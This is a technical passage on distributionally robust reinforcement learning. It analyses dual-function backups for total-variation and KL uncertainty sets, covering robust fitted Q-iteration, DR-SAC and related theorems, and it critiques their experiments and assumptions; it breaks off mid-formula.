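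The target at $s=0.6$ is $0.6-0.9\times3.6+0.9\times0.8\times4.2=0.384$. Fitting a line $Q(s)=ks$ to the five targets gives $k\approx3.49$. The exact worst-case backup has $k=3.88$, because the adversary moves the top fifth of the probability to value 0, which leaves an expectation of $3.2s$.

| Slope of the fitted $Q$ | Five records | Unlimited records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backup | 4.88 | 5.50 |
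| Separate threshold for each record | 4.10 | 4.60 |
| Shared threshold $g(s)=cs$ | 3.49 | 3.88 |

All three estimates from five records are low because the next-state values at $s=0.6$ and $s=1$ happened to be low. More records correct this error, but if each record has its own threshold, the slope still settles at 4.60 instead of 3.88.

### When the dual function is wrong

Every threshold gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case expectation, so a badly fitted $g$ makes the backup too pessimistic. In Example C, the threshold $cs$ gives a bound of $(0.8c-c^2/20)s$ for $c$ up to 10. The bound is highest at $c=8$, where it is $3.2s$. It is $3.15s$ at $c=7$ but only $2.4s$ at $c=4$. At $c=0$ it is 0, so the target is just the immediate reward. The agent therefore almost ignores future rewards if the dual network's output is still near zero early in training.

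The proof by Panaganti and colleagues uses this one-sidedness. Since no $g$ can push the backup above its true value, the average absolute error of the backup over the data is exactly $\gamma$ times the excess of the dual loss $L(g)$ over its minimum.

The effect of an error in $g$ depends on the spread of next-state values. In Example C the values are evenly spread, so the objective is rounded at its peak and small errors have little effect. If the next state is certain, the objective has a sharp peak at $g=V(s')$. A threshold one unit too low then reduces the estimated expectation by $1-\rho$, and a threshold one unit too high reduces it by $\rho$.

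Next-state values can form two clusters, for example when a robot either falls or stays upright. As the chance of falling changes across states, the quantile can jump from one cluster to the other, and a smooth $g$ cannot follow the jump. It takes intermediate values instead, but these do little harm because the dual objective is nearly flat between the clusters at the states where the jump occurs.

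The lower bound holds on average only if $g$ does not depend on the next states used in the targets. Panaganti and colleagues use the same records for both regressions, so a very flexible $g$ can make the backup too optimistic, as the middle row of the last table shows. For a fixed value function, fitting $g$ on half of the data and building the targets from the other half would restore the lower bound.

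### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $J^\pi$ be the robust value of policy $\pi$, averaged over starting states, and let $\pi^*$ be the optimal robust policy. Panaganti and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds with $N$ records, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_K}\le\frac{E_{\text{stop}}+E_{\text{class}}+E_{\text{data}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The loss from stopping after $K$ rounds is $E_{\text{stop}}=\gamma^K$. The other two errors are

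$$E_{\text{class}}=\sqrt C\,\big(\gamma\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}+\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}\big),\qquad E_{\text{data}}=\frac{48}{\rho(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{2C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ are the sets of functions from which the algorithm picks $Q$ and $g$. $E_{\text{class}}$ comes from the limits of these two classes, and $E_{\text{data}}$ comes from having finitely many records. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

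- The data cover every policy. No policy, run in the nominal model, visits any state-action pair more than $\sqrt C$ times as often as the pair occurs in the data.
- The class for $Q$ is nearly complete. For every $Q$ in the class, some other member matches its worst-case backup with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_c$.
- The class for $g$ satisfies dual realisability. For every $Q$, it contains a dual function whose loss $L(g)$ is within $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ of the lowest loss that any integrable function achieves.
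- The fail state exists under every model in the uncertainty set.

The data need to cover only what happens in the nominal model, even though the robust value depends on the worst-case model. This is because the total-variation adversary takes probability away from ordinary next states and can move all the probability it removes to the fail state, whose value is known. The worst-case expectations of two value functions therefore differ by at most the nominal average of their absolute difference.

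The proof uses somewhat stronger conditions than those listed. It applies completeness to the backup computed with every $g$ in the class, but the assumption covers only the exact worst-case backup. It also applies the coverage bound to the pairs visited at each step, but the assumption bounds only a discounted average over all steps.

The factor $1/\rho$ comes from the loose upper limit that Panaganti and colleagues place on $g$, which makes the largest possible loss and target proportional to $1/\rho$. They attribute the factor to robustness, but the same argument gives a bound without it under the tighter limit of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because losses and targets then stay within a range that does not depend on $\rho$. The tighter limit also removes an oddity in the theorem, whose bound becomes infinite as the radius shrinks and the problem turns into an ordinary one.

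The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for bounding its size. With $\gamma=0.99$, no policy's value can exceed 100, but with $\rho=0.5$ and a million records, the data term $E_{\text{data}}/(1-\gamma)^2$ is about 136,000 even if $C$ and the logarithm are both 1. The required number of records matches a known bound for non-robust fitted Q-iteration, except for the factor $1/\rho^2$ and the contribution of $\log|\mathcal G|$.

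The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, so the theorem as stated does not cover the continuous control tasks on which Panaganti and colleagues tested the method. The sets can be arbitrarily large, however, because their sizes do not appear in the bound, and the interchange step also holds in continuous spaces. Panaganti and colleagues also take $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ to be finite, but note that covering numbers, which count how many functions suffice to approximate a class, can replace $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ for infinite classes.

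### The original experiments

The practical version uses neural networks and builds on batch-constrained deep Q-learning, an offline method that keeps the agent close to actions in the dataset. A generative network generates candidate actions like those in the data, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent picks the one with the highest $Q$. The dual function is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, while the hidden layers of the $Q$ network have 400 and 300 units. The non-robust baseline has the same architecture without the dual network.

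Panaganti and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), controlling a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper) and controlling a two-legged running robot (Half-Cheetah). They trained on data from the standard simulator, tested with changed physical parameters, and averaged results over 20 random seeds. They chose the radius $\rho$ by grid search from 0.2 to 0.6, settling on $\rho=0.5$ for CartPole and Hopper and $\rho=0.3$ for Half-Cheetah.

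On CartPole, when a random action replaced the agent's choice 40 per cent of the time, the robust method earned 75 per cent more reward than the baseline. It performed about as well as an earlier robust method that needs fresh data from several different models. The gains on the two robots were also large:

| Change to the simulator | Non-robust reward | Robust reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | about 1,400 | 3,200 |
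| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | about 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | about 5,500 |

On a public benchmark dataset, the two methods performed about equally when the changes instead affected Hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness, or Half-Cheetah's damping or joint friction. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the data were not representative enough with respect to those parameters. If the grid search scored each radius in the same altered simulators as the final test, the comparison may have favored the robust method, because its radius was tuned to the test and the baseline had no such setting.

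A more basic difficulty is that these simulators are deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. The best dual function is then $g(s,a)=V(s')$, and the exact worst-case backup is $r+\gamma(1-\rho)V(s')$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.5$, this is the ordinary backup with a discount factor of 0.495, so a reward ten steps away has a weight below one thousandth. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration with that discount factor has the same fixed point, but the experiments did not include it as a baseline. The gains may therefore come from a shorter planning horizon combined with actions that stay close to the data.

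### The re-run in DR-SAC

The experiments in *DR-SAC*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, include a re-run of robust fitted Q-iteration with the original code. They show how expensive the dual regression is. The code takes 1,000 gradient steps to fit $g$ in every update, and training takes 11 to 14 times as long as for the non-robust version:

| Task | Non-robust, minutes | Robust, minutes |
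|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 93 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 17 | 238 |
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 14 | 159 |

Fewer steps save time but lower the reward, even in the unaltered LunarLander simulator:

| Gradient steps per dual fit | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time, minutes | 12 | 21 | 139 | 238 |
| Reward | 175.9 | 181.9 | 192.9 | 201.2 |

*DR-SAC* attributes the slow convergence to the structure of the loss. The slope of the quantile loss could explain it, because the slope at a record is either $\rho$ or $-(1-\rho)$ however far $g$ is from the next-state value, so a large error produces no stronger correction than a small one. The drop in reward is also consistent with an unfinished dual fit, since a poor $g$ can only lower the targets, and even small errors matter in a deterministic simulator.

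Robust fitted Q-iteration performed poorly on HalfCheetah and on Pendulum, where the agent must swing up and balance a pendulum, even when the simulator was unchanged. The non-robust version also failed on both tasks, so the dual function cannot be the only cause. *DR-SAC* suggests that the architecture may be poorly matched to the data. The policy that generated the data took random actions 50 per cent of the time on Pendulum and 30 per cent on HalfCheetah, and the batch-constrained architecture keeps the agent close to the actions in the data.

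This explanation is plausible but untested. The original CartPole and Hopper data also included 30 per cent random actions, and the method worked there. The robust version has a further problem on Pendulum, where rewards are never positive. A fail state worth 0 would be the best state rather than the worst, so moving probability to it would raise the expectation.

The re-run is less informative about how robust the learned policies are. It sets the total-variation radius to the number that worked best as a KL radius for the competing method, for example 0.75 on CartPole. The two radii measure different things, and for a deterministic system a total-variation radius of 0.75 reduces a discount factor of 0.99 to about 0.25. Some of the weak results, such as scoring below the non-robust version on LunarLander with wind, could therefore reflect a badly chosen radius.

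### Learning the dual function online

An offline method needs previously collected data with good coverage. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* relaxes this requirement by adding data that the agent collects itself. It replaces the fixed radius with a penalty whose coefficient $\lambda$ is set in advance. In each round, it fits a dual function to the current $Q$, as robust fitted Q-iteration does.

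Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, keep the fixed radius and use no prior dataset at all. Their agent interacts with the nominal model for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. They learn both dual variables as functions, $g_\lambda(s,a)$ and $g_\eta(s,a)$, by minimising the average over records of

$$g_\lambda\rho-g_\eta+g_\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{g_\eta-V(s')}{g_\lambda}\Big),$$

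where $f^*$ is the convex conjugate from the two-variable dual. The interchange of minimum and average works as before, and the loss remains linear in the nominal distribution for any $f$-divergence.

The agent must also decide which data to collect. In the method of Ghosh and colleagues, it keeps a set of candidate $Q$ functions consistent with the data so far. A candidate stays in the set if its squared error against the estimated worst-case backup is within a tolerance of the lowest error in the function class. In each episode, the agent picks the candidate that predicts the highest value at the starting state, follows its policy, adds the new trajectory to the data and updates the set. If the prediction was too high, the candidate's error on the enlarged data tends to exceed the tolerance, which removes it from the set. The final policy is chosen at random from the $K$ policies used.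 Searching the set exactly is infeasible for neural networks, so the method is mainly a theoretical result.

Its guarantee concerns regret, which is the total shortfall in robust value over all episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K)\le\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d\,H^2B^2K}+\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}\Big).$$

Here $B$ bounds the dual loss, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, including $\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|)$. Since the first term grows as $\sqrt K$, its contribution to the average shortfall per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. The robust Bellman-Eluder dimension $d$ replaces the coverage constant. It is the length of the longest sequence of visiting patterns in which each pattern can expose an error in some candidate $Q$ that the earlier ones would have missed. If $d$ is small, data from a few well-chosen policies can reveal every important error.

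The bound does not explicitly include the number of states or actions, but in a finite table both $d$ and the hidden logarithm can be as large as the number of state-action pairs. The analysis also assumes exact completeness, and it requires dual realisability for the data that any policy might generate, not just for one fixed dataset. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ appears only once, whatever the number of episodes, although a dual class that cannot represent the right thresholds would normally cause some loss in every episode. The result is therefore easier to trust when $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}=0$, as Ghosh and colleagues assume when they derive sample requirements.

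For a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ with a total-variation ball, they need a number of samples of order

$$\frac{H^5\,\min(H,1/\rho)^2\,d\,\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|T/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $T=KH$ is the total number of steps. This stays finite as the radius shrinks. The adversary must also be confined to next states that the nominal model can produce, which KL and chi-square balls guarantee and total variation does not without a further assumption. Otherwise the required number of samples can grow exponentially, because an agent that learns only from the nominal model may never see the states that determine its worst case.

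For KL balls, the stated sample requirement is proportional to $\rho^2$. This cannot be right for very small radii, because the agent could then learn a nearly ordinary problem from almost no data. The general theorem also assumes a bounded dual loss, but the KL loss contains $\exp((g_\eta-V(s'))/g_\lambda)$, which can be huge when $g_\lambda$ is small and $g_\eta$ exceeds the next-state value. So although a single next state per pair gives an unbiased KL loss, that loss can be very noisy.

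## KL backups from one next state per state-action pair

Most methods for KL balls do not use the loss with both dual variables. They eliminate $\eta$ first and search only over $\lambda$. *DR-SAC* learns $\lambda$ as a function of state and action, and proves that the optimisation and the average over pairs can again change places. The best function therefore maximises

$$J(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[-\lambda(s,a)\log\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda(s,a)}\big]-\lambda(s,a)\rho\Big].$$

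The logarithm creates a double-sampling problem, since the data contain only one next state for each pair.

### One sample inside the logarithm

Replacing the expectation inside the logarithm with the single observed next state reduces the objective for a record to $V(s')-\lambda(s,a)\rho$, which is largest at $\lambda=0$ for any data. The fitted dual function therefore falls to zero everywhere, the target becomes $r+\gamma V(s')$, and the agent learns the ordinary backup at every radius $\rho$. The failure is not visible in the training curve, because the objective rises steadily to a higher value than the correct one.

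A lower limit on $\lambda$ does not help. If the code keeps $\lambda$ at or above 0.1 to avoid dividing by zero, then with $\rho=0.5$ every target drops by $0.05\gamma$. In a task that never ends, this lowers all values equally and leaves the policy unchanged.

Averaging the exponentials over the whole dataset before taking the logarithm causes the opposite error. Suppose one state-action pair always leads to a next state worth 0 and another always leads to a next state worth 1. A KL adversary cannot alter either transition, so the worst cases are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Pooling the two pairs produces the next-state distribution of Example B, whose worst case at $\rho=0.1$ is 0.28. This value is too low because pooling lets the adversary change which pair the agent is in, and the uncertainty set does not allow that.

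*DR-SAC* considers estimating $J$ correctly by splitting the data into two parts, one to supply state-action pairs and the other to supply next states for them. It points out that in a continuous space, none of the pairs from the first part appear in the second. It concludes that minimising an average loss over the records is infeasible for KL balls and that a generative model is necessary.

That conclusion holds for the one-variable dual but not for KL balls in general. *DR-SAC* attributes the difficulty to the nonlinear structure of the KL dual, which appears only after $\eta$ is eliminated.

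There are at least four ways to avoid the problem:

| Approach | Functions learned besides $Q$ | Limit on the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both dual variables | $\lambda(s,a)$ and $\eta(s,a)$ | radius $\rho$ |
| Fix $\lambda$ as a penalty | $\eta(s,a)$ | price $\lambda$ |
| Fix $\lambda$ and regress on exponentiated values | none | price $\lambda$ |
| Generate next states from a learned model | the model and $\lambda(s,a)$ | radius $\rho$ |

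### Learning both dual variables

With both variables, the loss of a single record is

$$\lambda(s,a)\,\rho-\eta(s,a)+\lambda(s,a)\exp\Big(\frac{\eta(s,a)-V(s')}{\lambda(s,a)}-1\Big).$$

The average of this expression over the data is an unbiased estimate of the true loss for any fixed pair of functions. The regression target for $Q$ is the reward minus $\gamma$ times the expression. As with total variation, badly chosen dual functions make the target too low on average, provided the learner chose them without using the next states that appear in the target.

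In Example B with $\rho=0.1$, the best dual variables are $\lambda\approx1.06$ and $\eta\approx1.45$. With these, the estimate is $-0.19$ for a next state of value 0 and 0.75 for a next state of value 1. The two estimates average 0.28, which is the true worst-case value. A regression across a hundred state-action pairs similar to Example B, with one next state each, would settle near 0.28, whereas the single-sample logarithm gives 0.50.

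The two functions must vary slowly between neighbouring pairs. If they could fit each record separately, the loss would be smallest at $\eta=V(s')+\lambda$ with $\lambda$ near zero, and the target would again be the ordinary one.

The general framework of Ghosh and colleagues includes this two-function KL loss, but for KL specifically they use the one-variable form and bound its size by a multiple of $H\rho$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The $\rho^2$ in their sample requirement comes from this bound. The bound fails at small radii, because the logarithmic term alone can be as large as $H$ at any radius. It also applies to an expression with an expectation inside the logarithm, whereas their algorithm minimises the loss on individual records.

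The loss that Ghosh and colleagues print for a single record has $-(V+\eta)/\lambda$, but their dual has $(\eta-V)/\lambda$. With the printed sign, the loss falls without limit as $\eta$ grows, so anyone implementing the method should also check the signs.

The main drawback of the two-function loss is the exponential. At the best dual variables, the exponential equals the adversary's weight $L(s')$, which averages 1. The noise is then modest. If next-state values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss of one record has standard deviation

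$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{e^{2\rho}-1}{2\rho}},$$

which is $1.05\sigma$ at $\rho=0.1$ and $3.7\sigma$ at $\rho=2$.

The loss can become extremely large when the dual variables are far from their best values, because raising $\eta$ by $\delta$ multiplies the exponential by $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. Suppose values range up to 100, but the next-state values at one pair have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and $\rho=0.125$. The best $\lambda$ is then $\sigma/\sqrt{2\rho}=1$. If the network for $\eta$ is 10 too high at this pair, as can easily happen early in training, the exponential and its contribution to the gradient are about 22,000 times too large. If $\eta$ is 10 too low, the exponential almost vanishes and the slope of the loss in $\eta$ is about $-1$. The total-variation loss has no such asymmetry, since its slope never exceeds 1 in size.

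The best $\lambda$ is proportional to the spread of next-state values, so the problem gets worse as the system becomes more predictable. In a deterministic simulator, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the loss tolerates no error in $\eta$. Setting a lower limit $\lambda_{\min}$ restores some tolerance. This lowers each worst-case expectation by at most $\lambda_{\min}\rho$, because the logarithmic term of the dual never decreases as $\lambda$ rises. With $\lambda_{\min}=1$ and $\rho=0.125$, the reduction is at most 0.125.

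How well this works with neural networks is an open question. Ghosh and colleagues ran their experiments only with total variation, and *DR-SAC* did not try the two-variable loss.

### Fixing the price instead of the radius

The learner no longer needs to find $\lambda$ if the designer chooses it in advance. The adversary then faces a penalty instead of a fixed radius:

$$(T_\lambda Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_P\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[V(s')]+\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^\circ_{s,a})\Big\}=r(s,a)-\gamma\lambda\log\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big].$$

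*Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* uses this penalised backup for a class of $f$-divergences, with $\eta(s,a)$ as the only dual function. For KL, each record's dual loss is $\lambda\exp((\eta-V)/\lambda-1)-\eta$.

The exponential remains, but the designer now controls how large it can get. With values between 0 and 100 and $\lambda=50$, the best $\eta$ always lies between 50 and 150. If the network's output stays in that range, the exponential cannot exceed $e^2\approx7.4$. With $\lambda=5$, the corresponding limit is $e^{20}$, about 500 million.

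The penalised problem is not the same as the one with a fixed radius. The paper calls it an equivalent alternative form, while Ghosh and colleagues say that the two differ fundamentally. At a single state-action pair, every price corresponds to some radius. Across pairs, one price corresponds to many different radii, as Examples A and B show for $\lambda=5$:

| | Nominal expectation | Penalised value | Divergence at the adversary's choice |
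|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 7.7 | 6.76 | 0.194 |
| Example B | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.005 |

The adversary moves nearly forty times as far in Example A, where the values are more spread out and each unit of divergence lowers the expected value more. For normally distributed values with standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalised backup subtracts $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$ from the mean, and the ball subtracts $\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. Fixing $\lambda$ therefore protects mainly against the riskiest transitions and hardly changes the others. If a change in friction affects every transition to a similar degree, a common radius $\rho$ describes it better.

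The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by 100 requires multiplying $\lambda$ by 100 to keep the same adversary, whereas a KL radius can stay the same.

The penalised value is also not an expected return under any single model. In Example A, 0.97 of the 6.76 is the adversary's penalty, which the agent never receives as reward. Subtracting $\lambda\rho$ from the penalised value gives a lower bound on the worst case over a ball of radius $\rho$, but a single $\lambda$ cannot make this bound tight everywhere. At $\rho=0.194$ and $\lambda=5$, the bound is exact for Example A. For Example B, the bound is $-0.49$, while the true worst case is about 0.20.

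The guarantee also requires broader data coverage than the one for total variation. The data must cover every state-action pair that any policy would visit under any model within KL divergence $1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))$ of the nominal one. Models beyond this limit don't matter because the adversary gains nothing from a penalty larger than the largest possible value. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=5$, the limit is 20, which admits models that hardly resemble the system that generated the data. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the requirement but makes the agent less robust.

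### Regressing on exponentiated values

With $\lambda$ fixed, the learner can avoid dual functions altogether. The penalised backup depends on the nominal model only through

$$Z(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big],$$

which is an ordinary conditional expectation. Least squares can estimate it with $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ as the target, one next state per pair. The learner applies the logarithm afterwards, to the fitted function: $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\gamma\lambda\log Z(s,a)$.

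*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) derives this structure from the theory of risk. A convex risk measure assigns a number to an uncertain outcome so that better outcomes have lower risk, adding a guaranteed amount $m$ lowers the risk by $m$, and a blend of two prospects is no riskier than the average of their risks. One example is the entropic risk, $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}^\circ[e^{-V/\lambda}]$. The paper proves, for finite sets of states and actions, that an agent that subtracts this risk at every step has the same values and the same optimal policy as one that faces an adversary with KL penalty weight $\lambda$. The optimal policy is deterministic and the same at every step.

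Zhang and colleagues use the equivalence to build an offline method called robust fitted-Z iteration. They describe it as simpler than robust fitted Q-iteration and less demanding in its assumptions. Working with $Z$ explains why such a simplification is possible. If the reward function is known, the target follows directly from the previous round's $Z$:

$$e^{-V(s')/\lambda}=\min_b\,e^{-r(s',b)/\lambda}\,Z(s',b)^\gamma.$$

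Each round then needs only one regression, and the method no longer needs to assume dual realisability, which means that the class of dual functions contains the correct one.

Taking the logarithm of an estimate of $Z$ still introduces some upward bias, but this bias shrinks as the regression pools more records. In Example B with $\lambda=1.06$, the targets are 1 and 0.389, with mean $Z\approx0.695$. If the fit at a pair effectively averages a hundred neighbouring records, the bias in $-\lambda\log Z$ is only about 0.001.

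More seriously, the regression is least accurate at the most valuable pairs, which are the ones an agent most needs to compare. Suppose values range from 0 to 100 and $\lambda=5$. A pair whose next state is worth 100 has $Z=e^{-20}$, about two billionths. An error of 0.001 in $Z$ barely affects the squared loss, but a fitted value of 0.001 implies a next-state value of only $-5\log0.001\approx35$. If the fitted value is negative, the logarithm is undefined. With $\lambda=50$, the same error changes the value for this pair by less than 0.4.

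The bound for the method of Zhang and colleagues has a matching weakness. As *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* lists it, the error is proportional to

$$\frac{\lambda V_{\max}^2\,e^{V_{\max}/\lambda}}{\sqrt N},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $N$ is the number of records. The required number of records therefore contains the factor $e^{2V_{\max}/\lambda}$. With $V_{\max}=100$, this is about 55 at $\lambda=50$ and about $2\times10^{17}$ at $\lambda=5$.

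The dual loss with fixed $\lambda$ estimates the same quantity, since its best $\eta$ equals $\lambda-\lambda\log Z$, but it weights errors differently. Near the optimum, an error of $\delta$ in $\eta$ raises the dual loss by about $\delta^2/(2\lambda)$ at every pair, regardless of the pair's value. The same error adds an amount proportional to $Z^2$ to the squared loss for $Z$, and $Z^2$ is close to zero at high-value pairs. The dual loss therefore stays accurate at high-value pairs, where the regression on $Z$ becomes inaccurate, but its gradients can explode.

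Exponentiated regression can also handle a fixed radius $\rho$. For the current value function, the learner fits a separate $Z_\lambda$ for each $\lambda$ on a grid, then takes the largest value of $-\lambda\log Z_\lambda(s,a)-\lambda\rho$ at each state-action pair. Every regression uses one next state per pair, so this is a second way to estimate the worst-case backup over a KL ball without a generative model. It requires one regression per grid point, and picking the largest of several noisy estimates introduces a small upward bias.

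### Generating next states from a learned model

*DR-SAC* keeps the fixed radius and the one-variable dual, and gets the missing next states from a learned transition model. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a policy network alongside value networks and gives the policy a bonus for choosing actions randomly. The value of a next state is therefore an average over the policy's actions plus this bonus, instead of a maximum over actions.

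The transition model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder turns each record into a distribution over a short vector, and a decoder reconstructs the next state from the state, the action and a vector drawn from that distribution. Training keeps these distributions close to a standard normal one. To generate new next states for a pair, the algorithm feeds the decoder random normal vectors. Each training step has four parts:

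1. Update the autoencoder on a batch of records.
2. Generate $m$ next states $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_m$ for every pair in the batch.
3. Improve the network for $\lambda(s,a)$ by gradient steps on $-\lambda\log\big(\tfrac1m\sum_i e^{-V(\tilde s_i)/\lambda}\big)-\lambda\rho$.
4. Update the value networks, using the resulting worst-case target for $Q$, and then update the policy.

Five gradient steps are enough in the third part. Learning $\lambda$ as a function is also much faster than solving for it separately at every pair. On Pendulum, the version with a learned function took 4.7 minutes for 10,000 training steps, compared with 260 minutes for 8,000 steps when solving at every pair, and it was about as robust.

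### Results in five environments

The experiments train each agent on a million records from an unaltered simulator and test it in altered ones:

| Task | Change at test time | *DR-SAC* compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | engine power reduced by 30% | 9.8 times the reward |
| LunarLander | engine power changed by 20% | 240, against less than 180 |
| CartPole | observation noise with standard deviation 0.2 or 0.3 | over 75% more reward |
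| Pendulum | length changed by 20% | 35% better |
| HalfCheetah | damping of the back joints changed by up to 50% | above 6,300, while SAC falls below 5,950 |

On Reacher, the robust agent scored best at every level of observation noise.

The figure of 9.8 comes from a single perturbation and overstates the typical gain. LunarLander gives negative rewards for crashes, so a badly flown lander can score close to zero, and dividing by that score produces a large ratio. On HalfCheetah the gap is only about 6 per cent. The experiments also used a grid search to pick the radius with the best robustness for each task, from 0.2 on Reacher and HalfCheetah to 0.75 on CartPole, while SAC has no corresponding setting to tune.

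The extra computation is moderate. Training took 4 minutes on CartPole (2 for SAC), 36 on LunarLander (16 for SAC) and 32 on Reacher (13 for SAC). The main text gives the increase as at most 2.6 times, but the appendix gives 3.6 times in one place, and the Pendulum run took 2.8 times as long as SAC.

Replacing the autoencoder with other generative models did not improve results. Diffusion models, which generate a sample by removing noise in many small steps, gave similar robustness on Pendulum but took at least 4.5 times as long to train. Normalising flows, which transform random noise through a chain of invertible functions, were unstable on Pendulum even in the unaltered simulator.

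### The bias that remains

The plug-in bias remains when the backup uses a finite number $m$ of generated next states. For normally distributed values and a small radius, the backup misses about $1/(2m)$ of the intended reduction, or 5 per cent at $m=10$. *DR-SAC* does not report its value of $m$. Generating more samples takes little compute, though, and the multilevel estimator could remove this part of the bias because the learned model acts as a simulator.

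Neither remedy corrects errors in the learned model, and these errors shift the centre of the ball. The backup is too optimistic if the model generates too little variation and too pessimistic if it generates too much. If the standard deviation of next-state values is 1 under the nominal model and 1.5 under the learned one, then at $\rho=0.5$ the backup subtracts 1.5 from the mean instead of 1.

The guarantee in *DR-SAC* covers only this model error, not the error from using a finite $m$. It assumes that the learned and nominal distributions have the same support and that the KL divergence between them is at most $\varepsilon_1^2$. The bound on the backup error is proportional to $\varepsilon_1$ but also contains the factor $e^{V_{\max}/\underline\lambda}$, where $\underline\lambda$ is at most one half. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is at least $e^{200}$, so the bound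 is too loose to be useful in practice.

In most of the test environments, the agent's robustness may come from model error. Apart from LunarLander, which adds slight randomness to the engines, the simulators are deterministic, so a KL adversary cannot change their transitions. If the autoencoder were perfect, all $m$ generated next states would be identical and the algorithm would reduce to SAC. Any robustness from the worst-case backup must therefore come from variation that the autoencoder adds around the true next state.

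That variation could still be useful because it lowers the value of an action when small changes in the next state would greatly reduce the return. This caution is sensible when masses or lengths may change, but its strength depends on the autoencoder's errors as well as on $\rho$. In tests on Pendulum with vectors of length 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, the advantage over SAC held for lengths between 5 and 20. Running the algorithm with next states from the real simulator instead of generated ones would separate the two effects. On the deterministic tasks, any advantage that remained could not come from the KL ball.

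## When the adversary can only reweight next states that were observed

A KL adversary cannot add next states outside the nominal model's support. This limit comes from the uncertainty set, so it remains even if the learner knows the nominal model exactly. Sampling adds a separate limit, because an adversary that works with an empirical distribution can put probability only on next states in the sample.

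In Example A, with a total-variation radius of 0.2, the worst case is 5.7 when the adversary can use every state. An adversary confined to the nominal support must move probability to the state worth 2 instead of the fallen state, which raises the worst case to 6.1. A sample of ten draws misses the state worth 2 about 35 per cent of the time. If the learner has only seven draws worth 10 and three worth 5, the adversary's worst option is to move probability to the state worth 5, and the estimate is 7.5. Of the increase from 6.1 to 7.5, 0.8 comes from the sample's higher mean and 0.6 from its higher minimum.

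### The infimum in the total-variation backup

The exact total-variation backup contains $\inf_{s''}V(s'')$, the lowest value anywhere in the state space. Suppose the lowest value that the nominal model can produce from $(s,a)$ is $m_{s,a}$, and the lowest value anywhere is $m$. The adversary takes the same probability from the best next states in both cases and only the destination differs, so confining it to the nominal support raises the worst case by exactly

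$$\rho\,(m_{s,a}-m).$$

In Example A this is $0.2\times(2-0)=0.4$. The value of $m$ cannot be determined from next states drawn from $(s,a)$, and Panaganti and colleagues note that finding it is simple in the tabular case but infeasible with function approximation, where it would require searching all states.

Papers differ on whether the adversary can move probability outside the nominal support. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that earlier work implicitly ruled this out by defining total variation through the density ratio. They prove the same dual formula without that restriction. The formula with the infimum over all states is therefore correct for the unconfined adversary. For the confined adversary, it is correct only if $m_{s,a}=m$, and in Example A it would give 5.7 instead of 6.1.

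The choice can change which action is best. Compare Example A with a safe action that always leads to a state worth 7:

| Adversary, $\rho=0.2$ | Safe action | Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Any state, lowest value 0 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Nominal support only | 7.0 | 6.1 |

An adversary that is not limited to observed next states can make even the safe action fail, so having a certain outcome gives that action little advantage. When the adversary can only reweight observed next states, it cannot change the safe action's outcome, and the safe action becomes the better choice by a wide margin.

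### Assuming a fail state

Panaganti and colleagues avoid the search by assuming a fail state, which sets the infimum to 0. They consider this assumption mild because fail states arise naturally, for example when a robot collapses and cannot get up.

The assumption is less important for the policy than it looks. The infimum is the same number for every state-action pair, so it adds the same amount, $\gamma\rho m$, to every target. Suppose the learner uses a fixed constant that is $\delta$ too high. If the task never ends, every learned value rises by

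$$\frac{\gamma\rho\,\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\rho},$$

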